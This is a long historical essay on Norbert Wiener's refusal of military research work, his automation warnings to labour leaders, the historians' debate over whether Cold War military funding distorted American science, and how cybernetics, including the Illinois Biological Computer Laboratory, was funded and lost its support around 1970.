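Perhaps the most damaging objection to the letter is that other people would supply whatever Wiener withheld. He admitted as much when he called his refusal a protest "pro forma". Fenwick also noted that the position had limited utility, as Wiener recognized, and said that critics with lower morals but more consistent logic had already attacked it successfully.

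How easily Wiener could be replaced depended on what he was withholding. Copies of his wartime reports were the easiest thing to replace. The Air Materiel Command's Air Documents Division, at Wright Field in Ohio, reproduced his final fire-control report of December 1942, a companion to the paper he refused to send. The division catalogued the report under the mistaken name Herbert Wiener and could supply it to weapons engineers without his help.

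Wiener's theory was almost as easy to replace. The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had published much of the same mathematics of prediction in 1941, though in a form less convenient for engineers. Wiener's personal advice was harder to find elsewhere, but he may have overrated even that. During the war he had shown little interest in the uranium problem, partly because he felt that others could not do the predictor work as well without him. But the simpler rule adapted from Bode then scored slightly more hits than his method.

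Wiener gave up the thought of suppressing his newer ideas on computing and automatic control because they "belonged to the times rather than to myself". He also feared that whoever rediscovered them might say less about the social dangers. *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948), a passage from his book that he wrote in 1947, had already argued that suppression would only leave the subject to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". He must have come to this view within a year or so of telling the missile researcher that he did not expect to publish dangerous work.

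One objection to refusing weapons work is that somebody else will do it, so refusing makes no difference. A separate objection is that whoever does it instead will be worse, so refusing does harm. Wiener chose to publish his ideas with warnings attached. He did not take the second objection as a reason to join the missile programme and try to act as a moral check on it, though it sounds like one.

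Replaceability is also a suspiciously convenient argument, because almost anyone on a large project can use it. Suppose a missile project needs one expert adviser and ten people could do the job, each deciding independently whether to refuse. One person's refusal stops the project from finding an adviser only if the other nine also refuse. If each has an even chance of refusing, that happens about once in five hundred times, but if each has a 90 per cent chance, it happens about 39 per cent of the time. The numbers are invented, but they show that a refusal is much more likely to matter when others are inclined to refuse too. Wiener therefore had a practical reason to make his refusal public, since it might persuade others to do the same.

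Delay can matter too. Wiener compared scientific secrets to military ciphers, which an army expects to protect a message for an hour, a day or perhaps a year, but not forever. He wanted to show that nobody could keep the atomic bomb secret permanently. But a temporary secret can still be worth keeping, just as a cipher is useful if it holds until the battle is over. Withholding a report that the researcher could get from Washington probably caused very little delay, but withholding a new, unpublished idea might have caused more.

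### From secrecy to publicity

Wiener's public warnings covered automatic factories as well as weapons. In the 1947 book passage, he argued that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm and that the next would devalue the human brain, at least for simple and routine decisions. His first union contacts were one or two senior people in the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a large union federation. They agreed with him that union officials knew a lot about wages and working conditions but were quite unprepared for a question this large.

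He tried again in August 1949. Wiener (1949), in *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, told the head of the car workers' union that a leading industrial corporation had asked him whether it should start making automatic control mechanisms. He had refused unconditionally because he did not want to be responsible for the unemployment he expected to follow. But he added that it was "manifestly not enough to take a negative attitude", since others would soon suggest such an obvious method to the company.

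Wiener then gave Reuther the advice he had withheld from the corporation. He would build a small, cheap, fast computer, feed it readings from photoelectric cells and thermometers, and let it drive the machinery and check the results. This could lead to a car assembly line without workers. He expected a crisis in ten to twenty years, or within two if a war took workers away and forced industry to replace them quickly.

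Wiener suggested to Reuther that the union might get ahead of the corporations by helping to produce the machines itself and using the profits to benefit labour. He also offered to support Reuther if he preferred to suppress the ideas completely, but warned that others would probably have the same ideas. If the union was not interested, Wiener thought he would have to look for an honest company, though he said he did not know of one strong enough to keep control of the results.

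This plan was far more practical than the one in the *Atlantic*. Wiener was now trying to get the technology to the people it would hurt before their employers had it, rather than keep it from everyone. Reuther was receptive and offered him space in the union's journals. But according to *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, his contact with labour never led to the coordinated planning he wanted. The same essay reports that more than a million American factory workers, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union, lost their jobs to automation in a first wave that began in the 1960s. Over longer periods, however, automation seems to have raised overall unemployment much less than Wiener feared.

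Managers were more receptive. Time's *Science* reported on a dinner of the Society for the Advancement of Management where Wiener was guest of honour, and called him a prophet to whom hard-headed businessmen now listened. Many of them agreed that his revolution was already under way. Wiener was pleased by their growing concern for the workers, but he was also explaining the automatic factory to the people most likely to build one.

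### What would count as success?

Wiener's turn to publicity looks like an admission that the letter was mistaken. Whether it was depends on what he wanted from the refusal.

If Wiener refused in order to prevent harm, success would mean that his refusal delayed the missile, made it work less well or stopped it from ever flying. There is no sign that it did, and he did not expect it to. The letter fails as an attempt at prevention. His later view that suppression was impossible confirms this, as does the 1949 book.

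He may instead have wanted to avoid taking part in the harm. In that case his refusal would succeed even if somebody else supplied the paper, because it depended only on his own conduct. A person who refuses to drive a getaway car has kept out of the robbery even if the gang finds another driver. This is probably the best explanation of why he stood by his refusal in "A Rebellious Scientist After Two Years", his essay of November 1948. By then he had published *Cybernetics* and had written that nobody could suppress its ideas. He could hardly have believed that withholding them from a particular officer would stop the technology, but he could still refuse to help.

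The weakness of this aim is that it can let scientists feel innocent while the missiles get built. *Arms and the Man*, an essay in Dissent on scientists and military work, raises the charge that abstaining is only a personal escape from responsibility. The charge is unfair to Wiener, who spent years warning the public, which took up his time and did some harm to his reputation. It would be fairer to a scientist who refused quietly and did nothing else.

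Wiener also wanted to persuade people, or he would not have sent the letter to other scientists. His refusal had to get their attention and change what some of them did, which it could do without inconveniencing the missile project.

According to the bibliography in *Wiener, Norbert*, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reprinted Wiener's letter in February 1947, a month after it first appeared. Fenwick introduced it to readers of *Labor Action*, a socialist weekly, as the work of "an honest and courageous man". A week later, he dismissed the revolt of scientists like Wiener as brave but utopian. He thought only socialism could remove the causes of modern war.

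There is much less evidence that the letter changed what scientists did. General Leslie Groves, who had run the atomic bomb project, later said that almost all of the rebellious atomic scientists had returned to government research because they found it too exciting to stay away. Many of them probably returned because they needed the work. *Arms and the Man* points out that military agencies directly or indirectly subsidized most jobs in science, so many scientists could not refuse military work without leaving science.

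## Whether a military patron changes the science

Wiener's second argument against military money was that large payments from the armed services made the science itself worse, whether or not the research ever led to a weapon. He had already stated this view in the title of his August 1947 *Bulletin* article about unfit almoners. *Military support of American science, a danger?* (Ridenour and Einstein, 1947) discussed the same question in the same issue. Wiener returned to the question in the epilogue of his autobiography, in a talk at Wabash College in Indiana, and in "Science: The Megabuck Era", a 1958 article for the *New Republic*.

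### Wiener's case against large-scale science

According to Time, Wiener said at Wabash that the core of American science before the Second World War had been individual scholars who shared their work freely. Radar and the atomic bomb were urgent, so administrators put every available young scientist on them. Many could not yet work independently, and much of the work was secret, so the administrators cut the problems into small pieces. A scientist might not know what larger problem his piece belonged to, and his superiors often discouraged his curiosity about it.

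Wiener thought that a scientist who saw only one part of a problem could not notice that the larger problem was badly posed, or that his own result would solve a different one. He also thought that secrecy protected poor work, because outsiders could not inspect it.

Wiener disliked the people who ran this system almost as much. He complained that laboratories valued scientists by how much money they spent, and that great original thinkers were giving way to administrators who kept staff and machines busy. According to Triclot's summary of the 1958 article, Wiener blamed the new "science factory" for putting scientists under administrators who split up the work and kept the parts separate for military secrecy.

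Large laboratories also produced too many reports. Wiener wrote in the epilogue that if a theory as important as Einstein's came out as one of them, there was a good chance nobody would have the patience to find it. He compared mass research to monkeys at typewriters, who would eventually write all of Shakespeare along with nearly every possible piece of nonsense. Somebody would still have to throw the nonsense away, and he thought this was the real creative work.

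Wiener's last complaint was about how long discoveries take to become useful. Some of Leibniz's ideas were only then finding industrial uses, after about 250 years. A discovery that takes fifty years to become useful will rarely repay its funder, and Wiener doubted that a business, or a government department in a hurry for new weapons, could plan that far ahead. He wanted universities and foundations to look after such work because they expect to last.

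Much of what Wiener criticised in military research has little to do with the military. He blamed industrial laboratories for the same time clocks and short-term aims, and he told his Wabash audience that military secrecy had reinforced a policy companies were already adopting. Big projects involve big machines and divided labour, whoever funds them. He also admitted that his dislike of large laboratories might be "a limitation of my own nature", although he had met many young men who shared it.

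Wiener's career complicates his argument. He credited his continued ability to do useful work to the administrators of MIT, where he had spent thirty-six years in what he called a free atmosphere. Kaiser (2020), a historian of physics at MIT, describes the university as a microcosm of the national boom in defence-funded research, whose budget grew exponentially for most of two decades after a brief postwar dip. A university could evidently take a great deal of military money and still leave some professors alone, at least famous mathematicians who did not need a laboratory.

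### What counts as distortion

Historians have discussed the effect of military money on research as "distortion", meaning the difference between what scientists study under a patron and what they would have studied otherwise. A patron can distort a whole field even if nobody gives orders, every paper is correct, and every author follows their own curiosity.

Distortion is not always bad, either, since most people would have wanted physicists to work on radar in 1942. *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017), a discussion of Stuart Leslie's history of defence money at MIT and Stanford, makes this point about the war against fascism and concludes that university research for national security is not inherently improper.

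The simplest cause of distortion is selection among proposals. Suppose an agency receives a hundred proposals, of which fifty are good science and twenty of those also bear on something the agency needs. It funds the twenty. Scientists came up with those twenty ideas freely, but thirty equally sound proposals get nothing. After a few years, scientists learn which proposals succeed and write more like them. The Dissent essay on military work described the result as dependence and denied that anyone was bribing scientists.

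Favoured specialties then grow by themselves, because research money pays to train students who become professors and train more students. Physics Today's *Cold war science* gives the example of nonlinear optics, which studies how intense light changes the behaviour of the material it passes through. The historian Benjamin Wilson argued in 2015 that the field came from the prospect, in the early 1960s, of shooting down missiles with lasers. Its founders moved easily between secret work for government contractors and open research at elite universities.

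Restricting publication also changes a field by removing results that other people could have built on. DuBridge (1955), in *The American Scientist*, argued that a finding becomes part of science only when other scientists can read it and test it. He had directed the wartime radar laboratory at MIT and was now president of the California Institute of Technology, so he knew both secret and open research. He thought the two were usually easy to separate. Heinrich Hertz published his discovery of radio waves in 1887, and for fifty years thousands of people experimented with them in the open. When engineers worked out in the late 1930s how to detect hostile aircraft with radio waves, they rightly kept the design secret. But officials did not always respect the boundary, and in 1946 some tried to classify nuclear physics that had been in print for years.

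### Forman, Kevles and the missing comparison

The historian Paul Forman made the main case that military patronage distorts science in his 1987 article "Behind Quantum Electronics". He argued that military money had made American physics much larger and had also brought about "a qualitative change in its purposes and character", turning it towards techniques the armed services could use. Forman thought physicists were under an illusion that they chose their own problems, since national security needs determined which problems were funded.

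According to Forman's figures, as Kaiser reports them, American spending on basic research in physics grew by a factor of 25 in the fifteen years from the eve of the war. Defence-related agencies supplied 96 per cent of the money for basic physics in universities in 1949 and 98 per cent in 1954, even though Congress had created the civilian National Science Foundation in between.

Those percentages include money from the Atomic Energy Commission, a nominally civilian agency that was responsible for nuclear weapons but also paid for most of the large particle accelerators. By the early 1950s physicists joked that they were finding a new particle every month, and it is hard to see most of that work as weapons research. The government may have wanted a supply of nuclear physicists it could call on in a war, but that is a much less direct military purpose than building a better radar.

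Forman's percentages show that physics depended on defence money, but not what physicists would have studied with other funding. Daniel Kevles, his best-known critic, concentrated on this gap. In *Cold war and hot physics* (1990), he argued that the services had not seduced physicists away from some "true basic physics", because there was no undistorted physics to compare theirs with. Kevles agreed that defence agencies were the main patrons of civilian science between 1945 and 1957, but found that physics had flourished and diversified under them, in particle physics as well as in fields with obvious military uses, such as microelectronics.

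Kevles also emphasized that influence ran in both directions. Civilian scientists became close advisers to the government on weapons, gained access to the White House through a committee set up in 1951, and helped speed up the missile programme. This is good evidence against the view that physicists were passive victims of the Pentagon, though it would not have reassured Wiener.

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing postwar physics with different alternatives. Kevles and the historian of universities Roger Geiger compared it with the much smaller physics that would have existed without defence money. Forman's complaint makes more sense if the same money could have come through a civilian agency. With military contracts, a department with four people working on optics and four on gravitation might grow to twenty in optics and six in gravitation. Both fields would be larger than without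 the contracts, but gravitation's share of the department would have fallen from half to less than a quarter.

It is hard to know which comparison is more realistic. Congress might never have given a civilian agency so much, and DuBridge was still complaining in 1955 that the National Science Foundation's budget was inadequate. Military money also changed what other patrons funded. Foundations had paid for much of the early work in high-energy physics, but they moved towards biology and medicine when the services and industry began to support physics. The Navy's interest in electronics may therefore have indirectly helped some biologists get grants.

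Showing distortion, as defined above, requires only a definite alternative, such as a larger National Science Foundation, and evidence about what that alternative would have paid for. Kevles seems right that nobody can point to a pure physics from which the real one departed, but the definition doesn't require one. Most later historians hold a milder version of Forman's view, in which military money changed physics a great deal but physicists kept significant autonomy. In *Defending Cold War Science*, Wolfe agrees with Forman that the effects were pervasive and harmful, but objects that "following the money" leaves out large areas of science and cannot explain why officials expected pure research to help win the Cold War.

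### The Stanford contracts

Stanton Glantz, Norm Albers and several colleagues looked at whether military funding changes research by examining every Defense Department contract active at Stanford University on 9 February 1971. Glantz and Albers's 1974 article in *Science*, "Department of Defense R & D in the University", grew out of student-initiated courses at Stanford during the Vietnam War. The group counted 96 contracts for research, which came to $12.6 million, and another 15 for development, which came to $1.5 million. They compared the professors' descriptions of their projects with the descriptions that defence officials had filed for internal use.

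Scientists and their military sponsors often saw different purposes in the same research. One professor was studying amorphous semiconductors, materials whose atoms have no regular arrangement. The Army's file connected his work to night-vision devices, and he protested that there was "absolutely no connection". The chief scientist of the Army Research Office said he understood the professor's view but disagreed, adding that basic research, like beauty, was in the eye of the beholder. The Navy, meanwhile, supported physicists working with a superconducting accelerator. Most of the physics they did with its electron beam had no apparent military use, but an assistant secretary of the Navy told Congress that the giant refrigerator that cooled it could lead to more compact and efficient radar.

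Glantz and Albers concluded that the professors were doing objective research and that the department was buying what it needed. Outside referees judged each proposal's scientific merit, scientists in a military laboratory judged its usefulness, and the department paid only if both approved. It received between four and ten proposals for every one it accepted, so it did not need to pressure anyone, and the study found no coercion. Some steering happened earlier. The director of the Army's night-vision laboratory hoped that its presentations would help professors to "tailor research" to its work, and Stanford's engineering school advised its staff to stay in close touch with sponsors, especially when renewals were due.

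The study's most useful evidence comes from an interview with three defence research officials who handled the funding. They said that laser physics at Stanford would not have had the support it did without the department's interest, and that an agency such as the National Science Foundation would probably have funded different types of project. They thought theoretical statistics would also have developed in other areas. Forman's figures don't include this comparison with what would have happened without military funding.

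The study is limited to successful proposals at one university on one day. A list of good proposals that the department had turned down would have been more direct evidence of distortion. Most of the documents connecting research to particular weapons were secret, so the authors could seldom trace a contract all the way to a weapon. They also had to make educated guesses about which research need each Army contract served, because the Army's booklet of research needs left out the project numbers.

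The date of this evidence is also a problem, because the Mansfield Amendment of 1969 had limited defence research money to work with a direct military purpose. That gave officials a strong reason to exaggerate the usefulness of projects they already supported. The department conceded that there was some truth in the charge that the amendment had caused the differences between the two sets of descriptions. Glantz and Albers replied that most of the contracts were older than the amendment, and that an Army official had told them the files only recorded the principles he had always used. But he was unlikely to tell them that he had been paying for irrelevant work. The officials who spoke about lasers had the same incentive, although Wilson's history of nonlinear optics supports their account.

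### The Navy as a liberal patron

The best defence of military patronage is the ONR in its early years, when it let university scientists choose their problems and publish their results. Physics Today reports that half of the office's research and development money went to nonmilitary work, mostly at universities. A history excerpted by the Los Alamos Study Group describes Navy and Army representatives visiting university presidents after the war and telling them to keep their enlarged laboratories and devote themselves to theory. Even Philip Morrison, in his 1946 warning about military money, called the Navy's contracts "catholic" because they covered all kinds of work. The linguist Noam Chomsky, a fierce critic of American foreign policy, has said that the military did not care what researchers were doing and was simply a way to pass taxpayers' money to high technology.

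Wiener's complaints about secrecy and divided tasks hardly apply to contracts like these. Selection is harder to rule out because the ONR was so large. Wolfe writes that, by some estimates, it supplied more than three-quarters of all federal investment in scientific research in the late 1940s and early 1950s. That share must refer to a narrow category such as basic research, since Kevles puts total federal research and development spending at about a billion dollars a year by then, mainly through the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. But when one office pays for so much of a field, its preferences matter even if its staff are generous and well-meaning.

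Morrison predicted that military research would not produce enough frightening new weapons to justify its cost, that budgets would shrink, and that the fine print of contracts would begin to mention specific weapon problems. Science would then have been "bought by war on the installment plan". He was partly right. By 1971 a Stanford project needed a military laboratory's approval, but the instructions sent to professors did not ask them to explain the project's military relevance, and officials wrote that explanation themselves.

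DuBridge's view was more mixed than Morrison's. He had worked on defence problems for fifteen years without a break and had "nothing but admiration" for how most military agencies supported basic science. But he worried about support that rested on military value alone. He feared that subjects without an obvious military use would suffer, secrecy would spread, and people would come to think of basic research as a means to a particular end, when nobody could know in advance what it would find. And if defence budgets fell, the services would cut research especially hard to protect their fighting strength.

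He wanted other patrons to spend more on science, not the services to spend less. This seems a better remedy than simply replacing the Navy with a civilian agency, because civilian agencies set conditions too, and a scientist whom one patron rejects for a bad reason needs another to apply to. DuBridge complained that the Public Health Service, against the wishes of almost its entire scientific staff, had dropped certain researchers from its list of unclassified medical grants because of questions about their politics.

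DuBridge's worry about sudden cuts also looks reasonable in hindsight. According to Kaiser, the number of new physics doctorates grew twice as fast after the war as the number in all other fields combined, and when the boom ended, it fell more sharply than in any other field. Kaiser points to deliberate changes in policy and incentives. The number of young people cannot explain the pattern, since the share of Americans of graduate-school age was falling during the boom and rising during the crash.

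## Who paid for cybernetics

The sudden cuts that DuBridge worried about reached cybernetics around 1970. By then most of its American laboratory work depended on defence money, which is evidence against the view that Wiener's refusal had cut the field off from the military. Wiener lived on a professor's salary and did his research with help from a foundation. Many of the people who took up his subject did not object to military funding, and the armed services paid them for more than twenty years.

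### Wiener's own support

MIT paid Wiener's salary throughout the years of his refusal. The university's payroll cannot be completely separated from its military contracts, but a military officer could not stop Wiener's pay by declining to renew a contract.

Wiener's research costs were covered by the Rockefeller Foundation, whose *Annual Report 1947* (1947) records a grant of $27,500 over five years for him and Arturo Rosenblueth, who by then directed research at Mexico's National Institute of Cardiology. The two men were to visit each other's laboratories for six months at a time. They had already worked out a testable formula for how an impulse spreads over heart muscle, and they were also studying flutter and fibrillation, two disorders of the heart's rhythm.

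The grant was $5,500 a year for work in two countries, enough for travel, some help and some experiments, but not for a laboratory full of students. The total was slightly less than the NDRC had spent on the anti-aircraft predictor. In the same year the foundation gave Columbia University $75,000 for a five-year study of injuries to babies before and around birth, so Wiener's grant was modest even by the standards of private medical research.

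Wiener had found a civilian patron after the war, but he was still dealing with some of the same people he had dealt with during it. Two of the foundation's divisions shared the cost. Warren Weaver, whose wartime section had dropped the predictor, directed one of them, and Karl Compton, the president of MIT, was a trustee of the foundation.

Wiener's work on aids for disabled people is harder to separate from military money. Around 1950 he and Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer at MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics (RLE), worked on a glove that would turn speech into vibrations on a deaf person's fingers. The RLE housed the project and got most of its money from the armed services, so Wiener was probably using rooms and instruments that military contracts had paid for. In the 1960s the insurance company Liberty Mutual funded an electrically powered artificial arm that grew partly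 from Wiener's suggestions. Because it compensated injured workers, the company had a good commercial reason to want better artificial limbs.

### The Macy conferences

Private money also paid for the meetings that made cybernetics a field. The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a New York charity concerned mainly with medicine, held ten conferences on the subject between 1946 and 1953. Warren McCulloch, a psychiatrist who studied the nervous system, chaired them. The members included Wiener, von Neumann, Julian Bigelow and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. In 1947 the Rockefeller Foundation described the group as meeting twice a year to discuss how to apply "recent mathematical discoveries to biological and social problems".

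Other participants usually interrupted speakers with questions and objections, and the published transcripts kept the interruptions. When the English psychiatrist Ross Ashby explained homeostasis, or how a system keeps itself stable, Bigelow answered that it might be a beautiful replica of something, "but heaven only knows what". Müller, in *A Brief History of the BCL*, quotes the exchange as a sign that the group could disagree sharply while remaining cooperative.

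The conferences were cheap to run because the foundation paid only for people to travel, talk and read the transcripts. Nobody needed a military contract to attend, so Wiener and von Neumann could both take part despite their different views on working with the armed services. But the conferences did not fund laboratories. When they ended in 1953, people who wanted to build cybernetic machines or record from nerve cells had to find the money elsewhere.

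### The armed services at MIT

Technology and Society quotes Ronald Kline, who writes that cybernetics found "an American home in two military-funded, interdisciplinary research laboratories in the 1950s". These were the RLE at MIT and the Biological Computer Laboratory (BCL) at the University of Illinois.

The Army, Navy and Air Force supported the RLE jointly. This suited an interdisciplinary subject like cybernetics, because the laboratory's director could spread the services' money over many projects without finding a separate military sponsor for each.

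MIT's choice of Wiesner over Wiener to head its cybernetics unit seems unlikely to have been a professional snub, although Technology and Society treats it as one. Wiener had turned down the California computing post partly because he thought he would be a bad administrator, and a director of the RLE would have spent much of his time dealing with the armed services.

McCulloch joined the RLE in 1952, at about the time Wiener broke off relations with him. In a 1943 paper, McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts had treated a nerve cell as a switch that fires when it receives enough signals from other cells, and had shown that networks of such switches could carry out logical operations. At MIT they worked with the physiologist Jerome Lettvin, and later with Humberto Maturana, a biologist from Chile.

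The group's best-known paper, "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain", appeared in 1959. The four men recorded from fibres in a frog's optic nerve while they moved objects in front of its eye. Some fibres responded strongly to a small, dark, moving object and hardly at all to a change in the general lighting. The eye was evidently picking out things like flies before any signal reached the brain. Wiener had recommended physiology because it seemed so remote from war, but all three armed services helped pay for this work. In a note to the paper, the four thanked the Army, the Air Force, the Navy and Bell Telephone Laboratories for their support.

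### Bionics and the "cybernetics gap"

The Air Force also had its own programme. Jack Steele, an Air Force doctor at Wright Field in Ohio, coined the word "bionics" in the late 1950s for the study of living things as models for machines. A researcher would find out how an animal did something, describe the process mathematically, and build a device that did the same. In September 1960 the Air Force's development division at Wright held a symposium called "Living Prototypes – the Key to New Technology".

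From May 1959 to September 1961 the Wright base paid the BCL to study how the hearing of mammals analyses sound. The Air Force hoped to get electronic equipment that could do what animal hearing does. A dog can pick out a familiar voice in a noisy street, which the equipment of 1960 did badly. *Biological Computer Laboratory*, the University of Illinois Archives' inventory of the laboratory's papers, lists a folder from this contract with Steele's name on it, as well as further bionics meetings in 1961, 1963 and 1965.

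Jamie Hutchinson of the University of Illinois writes in the essay *Of Phantom Limbs and Foreign Bodies* (Open Humanities Press, 2013) that the BCL's bionics research yielded little of immediate practical value. That did not matter much while the Air Force had money to spare for basic research.

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) became interested in cybernetics because of the Soviet Union, where the field had official backing by the early 1960s. According to a review of Kline's book in Issues in Science and Technology, the agency created the American Society for Cybernetics in 1964 out of fear of a "cybernetics gap". The review gives no details of the CIA's part, and a learned society costs very little compared with a laboratory, so the episode is better evidence of official interest than of large payments. The Air Force was also interested. The University of Illinois Archives list a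 1966 report on cybernetics in Europe and the Soviet Union by Rowena Swanson, an official in the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, which was by then the BCL's main patron.

### The Biological Computer Laboratory

Heinz von Foerster, who founded the BCL, was a Viennese physicist and a newcomer to the field. During the war he had worked in Germany on basic physics that the Nazi government meant to use in weapons research, although Müller reports that none of his known results had a military application. His small book on memory, published in 1948, reached McCulloch, who invited him to the 1949 Macy conference. The group made him editor of its transcripts, partly to improve his English. McCulloch also helped him get a post at Illinois as head of the Electron Tube Laboratory.

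That laboratory already depended on the armed services. The University of Illinois Archives hold its reports on radio tubes to the Army Air Forces from 1946 onwards, and other reports to the Navy from 1947. But transistors were making tubes less important, and von Foerster was more interested in the Macy group's questions. He took a sabbatical with support from the Guggenheim Foundation, studied the nervous system with McCulloch at MIT, and went to Mexico to work with Rosenblueth. The BCL opened on 1 January 1958.

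Accounts differ on who paid for the BCL's opening. The University of Illinois Distributed Museum says von Foerster had secured Air Force funding. But Müller's list of sponsors, which he took from one of the laboratory's own reports, begins with an ONR contract that started the day the BCL opened, and its first Air Force contract dates from May 1959. The ONR contract's number, 1834(21), is in the same series as one the tube laboratory held, 1834(08), so von Foerster seems to have started by persuading an existing sponsor to pay for a new subject.

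The list has 25 entries up to 1974. It shows how many grants and contracts each sponsor awarded and when, but not the amounts.

| Sponsor | Grants and contracts | Dates | Examples of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 15 | 1959–72 | Hearing in mammals; many-valued logic; systems with "mind-like behavior" |
| Navy (ONR) | 1 | 1958–61 | Biological computers |
| Army | 1 | 1968–69 | A notation for movement |
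| National Institutes of Health | 2 | 1958–66 | Production of white blood cells |
| National Science Foundation | 2 | 1961–63 | Networks that detect properties of objects |
| NASA | 1 | 1967–68 | Mechanizing cognitive processes |
| Office of Education | 1 | 1967–70 | Storing and retrieving information |
| Wenner-Gren Foundation | 1 | 1965–66 | Cybernetics in anthropology |
| POINT Foundation | 1 | 1973–74 | "Cybernetics of cybernetics" |

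Seventeen of the 25 awards were military. Several of the Air Force grants were renewals, so the count may overstate or understate that service's share of the money, but it is consistent with Müller's statement that the Air Force and the Navy were the laboratory's main supporters. The list shows that Wiener's refusal did not cut the field off from defence money.

Müller writes in *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory* that the university and the department of electrical engineering covered only a fraction of the BCL's costs, and that von Foerster had to pay even a secretary from research money. Students also earned their living on the research projects. In return, the BCL had almost no teaching duties in its first decade and could ignore its department's priorities.

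Von Foerster used this freedom to hire people few engineering departments would have wanted. Ashby became a professor there in 1961. Gotthard Günther, a German philosopher, worked on systems of logic with more values than true and false, and the Air Force paid for this work from 1962 to 1970. The staff built artificial neurons and a device called the Numarete, which used a network of light-sensitive cells working in parallel to recognize how many objects were in front of it. Von Foerster and two colleagues published a forecast of world population that became known as the "Doomsday" study. The laboratory's publications eventually had just over a hundred authors and covered subjects as far apart as biochemistry and dance.

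The Army's contribution was more or less to dance. In 1968 and 1969 the Army Research Office supported a movement notation created by Noa Eshkol, an Israeli choreographer, and the architect Abraham Wachmann, both of whom have folders in the contract file. The notation could describe any movement of a body exactly. It was clearly a long way from a weapon, though an officer might conceivably have connected it with robots or the training of soldiers.

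The services did ask for progress reports. A three-year "cybernetic research" contract with the Wright base that began in April 1966 produced reports numbered up to 36, about one a month. The services seem to have got little else they could use. According to Müller, the BCL never supplied a product that the military used or considered valuable. He attributes the support to the enormous budgets the Air Force and Navy had for non-military basic research in the 1950s and 1960s.

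### A law against military influence

Senator Mike Mansfield, the Democratic majority leader, wanted to limit the Defense Department's role in universities at a time when many Americans opposed the Vietnam War. His amendment became section 203 of the military authorization act that President Nixon signed in November 1969. It forbade the department to use the act's funds for any research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

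This wording was a little milder than the demand for results with direct military applications that Müller describes. A project could still fail or take a long time, but an official now had to be able to name a military function and connect the project to it. Army officials did this for semiconductor research at Stanford, but such a connection would have been harder to defend for Günther's logic.

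The law therefore did the most harm to military-funded research with the least military use. Suppose the Air Force gives a university $1 million, of which $600,000 is for work on aircraft electronics and $400,000 is for basic science with no obvious use. The amendment doesn't affect the electronics money, but the $400,000 has to go to something more military unless officials can think of a military purpose for the basic science. If they can't, the researchers who depended on it lose their Air Force funding, and the share of the Air Force's money at the university that supports military projects rises from 60 to 100 per cent.

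Mansfield wanted civilian agencies, above all the National Science Foundation (NSF), to take over the basic research, but his amendment did not transfer any money to them. A scientist whose work no longer qualified had to submit a new application to the NSF and compete with everyone else who had just lost a military grant. As a result, a law that was supposed to protect universities from military influence could close a laboratory that had used military money to study philosophy and frogs' eyes.

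Müller's own list shows that the BCL was losing military awards before the amendment, so his view of the amendment as the laboratory's turning point is too simple. In April 1968 the laboratory had seven grants and contracts, five of them military. All five had expired by the end of September 1969, before the amendment became law, and the Air Force had awarded only two new grants by the time Nixon signed it. The laboratory had three awards at the start of 1970, one at the start of 1971 and none at the start of 1973.

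Officials may have expected the law, since Congress had debated it that summer. But Congress soon softened it. The act for the following year required only that research have, in the secretary of defense's opinion, a potential relationship to a military function. The Air Force gave von Foerster a new two-year grant from October 1970, and the artificial intelligence laboratories kept their defence money under the same law. The amendment made the BCL's work much harder to justify but did not automatically end it.

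### Losing the people in Washington

The BCL's other misfortune was that its Air Force support depended heavily on two people. Harold Wooster and Rowena Swanson ran the Directorate of Information Sciences in the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, and they liked unusual projects. They were planning a centre for cognitive science at the University of Georgia that would include the BCL group. The idea was several years old by then. The University of Illinois Archives have folders from 1966 headed "U. of Georgia Move" and an undated one on homes in Athens, Georgia.

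Around the end of 1969 the two lost their positions, and the Air Force dissolved the directorate. Ernst von Glasersfeld, who studied language at Georgia on one of its contracts, thought the main reason was that both were civilians in a military office. Shortly before his own contract ended in December 1969, Washington had promised to renew it with more money and at least one extra member of staff. On 6 January he learned by telegram that there had been no money since December. Three other people were working on his project, and he did not know what to do about them.

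Von Glasersfeld's contract was separate from the BCL's own, some of which lasted longer. Günther's grant ran until September 1970, and the last Air Force grant until September 1972. But the BCL's crisis started at the same time. Müller prints letters between the von Foerster and Günther families and concludes from them that changes in the directorate were the immediate cause of the crisis. This explanation fits the dates better than the amendment does, but the two are hard to separate because a new law against irrelevant research would also have been a good reason to close an office that funded it.

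In July 1970 von Foerster told Günther that he was in Washington nearly every second week, looking for money. He wrote that old sources of funding were closing all the time, that new ones stayed open only briefly, and that everyone there was afraid of dismissal or transfer. Back home, the staff were writing proposals and reports until well past midnight, weekends included, and he was trying to get as many students as possible through their doctorates and into jobs before the money ran out. A month later the head of his department told Günther that the Air Force would not support his new proposal.

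### The search for another patron

Von Foerster's proposals became more practical as his position got worse. The new Air Force grant was for "direct access intelligence systems", a kind of database that people could question in ordinary language. If the system could not answer, it was to store the user's question for later and reply with a question that would bring the user closer to a solution. He wanted terminals in places where people went every day. He asked the Air Force for $69,875 for the first year and, in June 1971, for $50,000 for the next.

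He tried civilian agencies as an alternative. He and a colleague asked the Office of Education for $139,000 to continue their work on information retrieval for another year, but the grant lapsed in August 1970. In February 1972 he applied to an NSF programme for research on national needs with a four-year plan for a "citizen-society problem solving interface". He asked for $917,841, or about $230,000 a year, more than three times what he had just asked the Air Force for.

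Anonymous reviewers objected to his proposals from this period on different grounds. A physiologist thought the machines could not cope with even the known range of human perception. A computer expert wanted a different programming language, and someone who was probably a social scientist doubted that a project about the nature of cognition would be of much social use. Another reviewer called the whole thing "so incredible that I hardly know how to describe my reaction". Müller suspects that this last reviewer was close to MIT, because the comments showed familiarity with its artificial intelligence projects.

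Müller plausibly blames the reception partly on how specialists judge interdisciplinary work. Swanson and Wooster could support an unusual laboratory because they believed in it, whereas a panel of experts will usually find a proposal covering five fields weak in at least one. But the reviewers may also have been right. Computers in 1972 were far from understanding ordinary questions on any subject, and by the laboratory's own record, its work in this area had not got beyond prototypes. Decades later, von Foerster still thought his chances had been extremely good.

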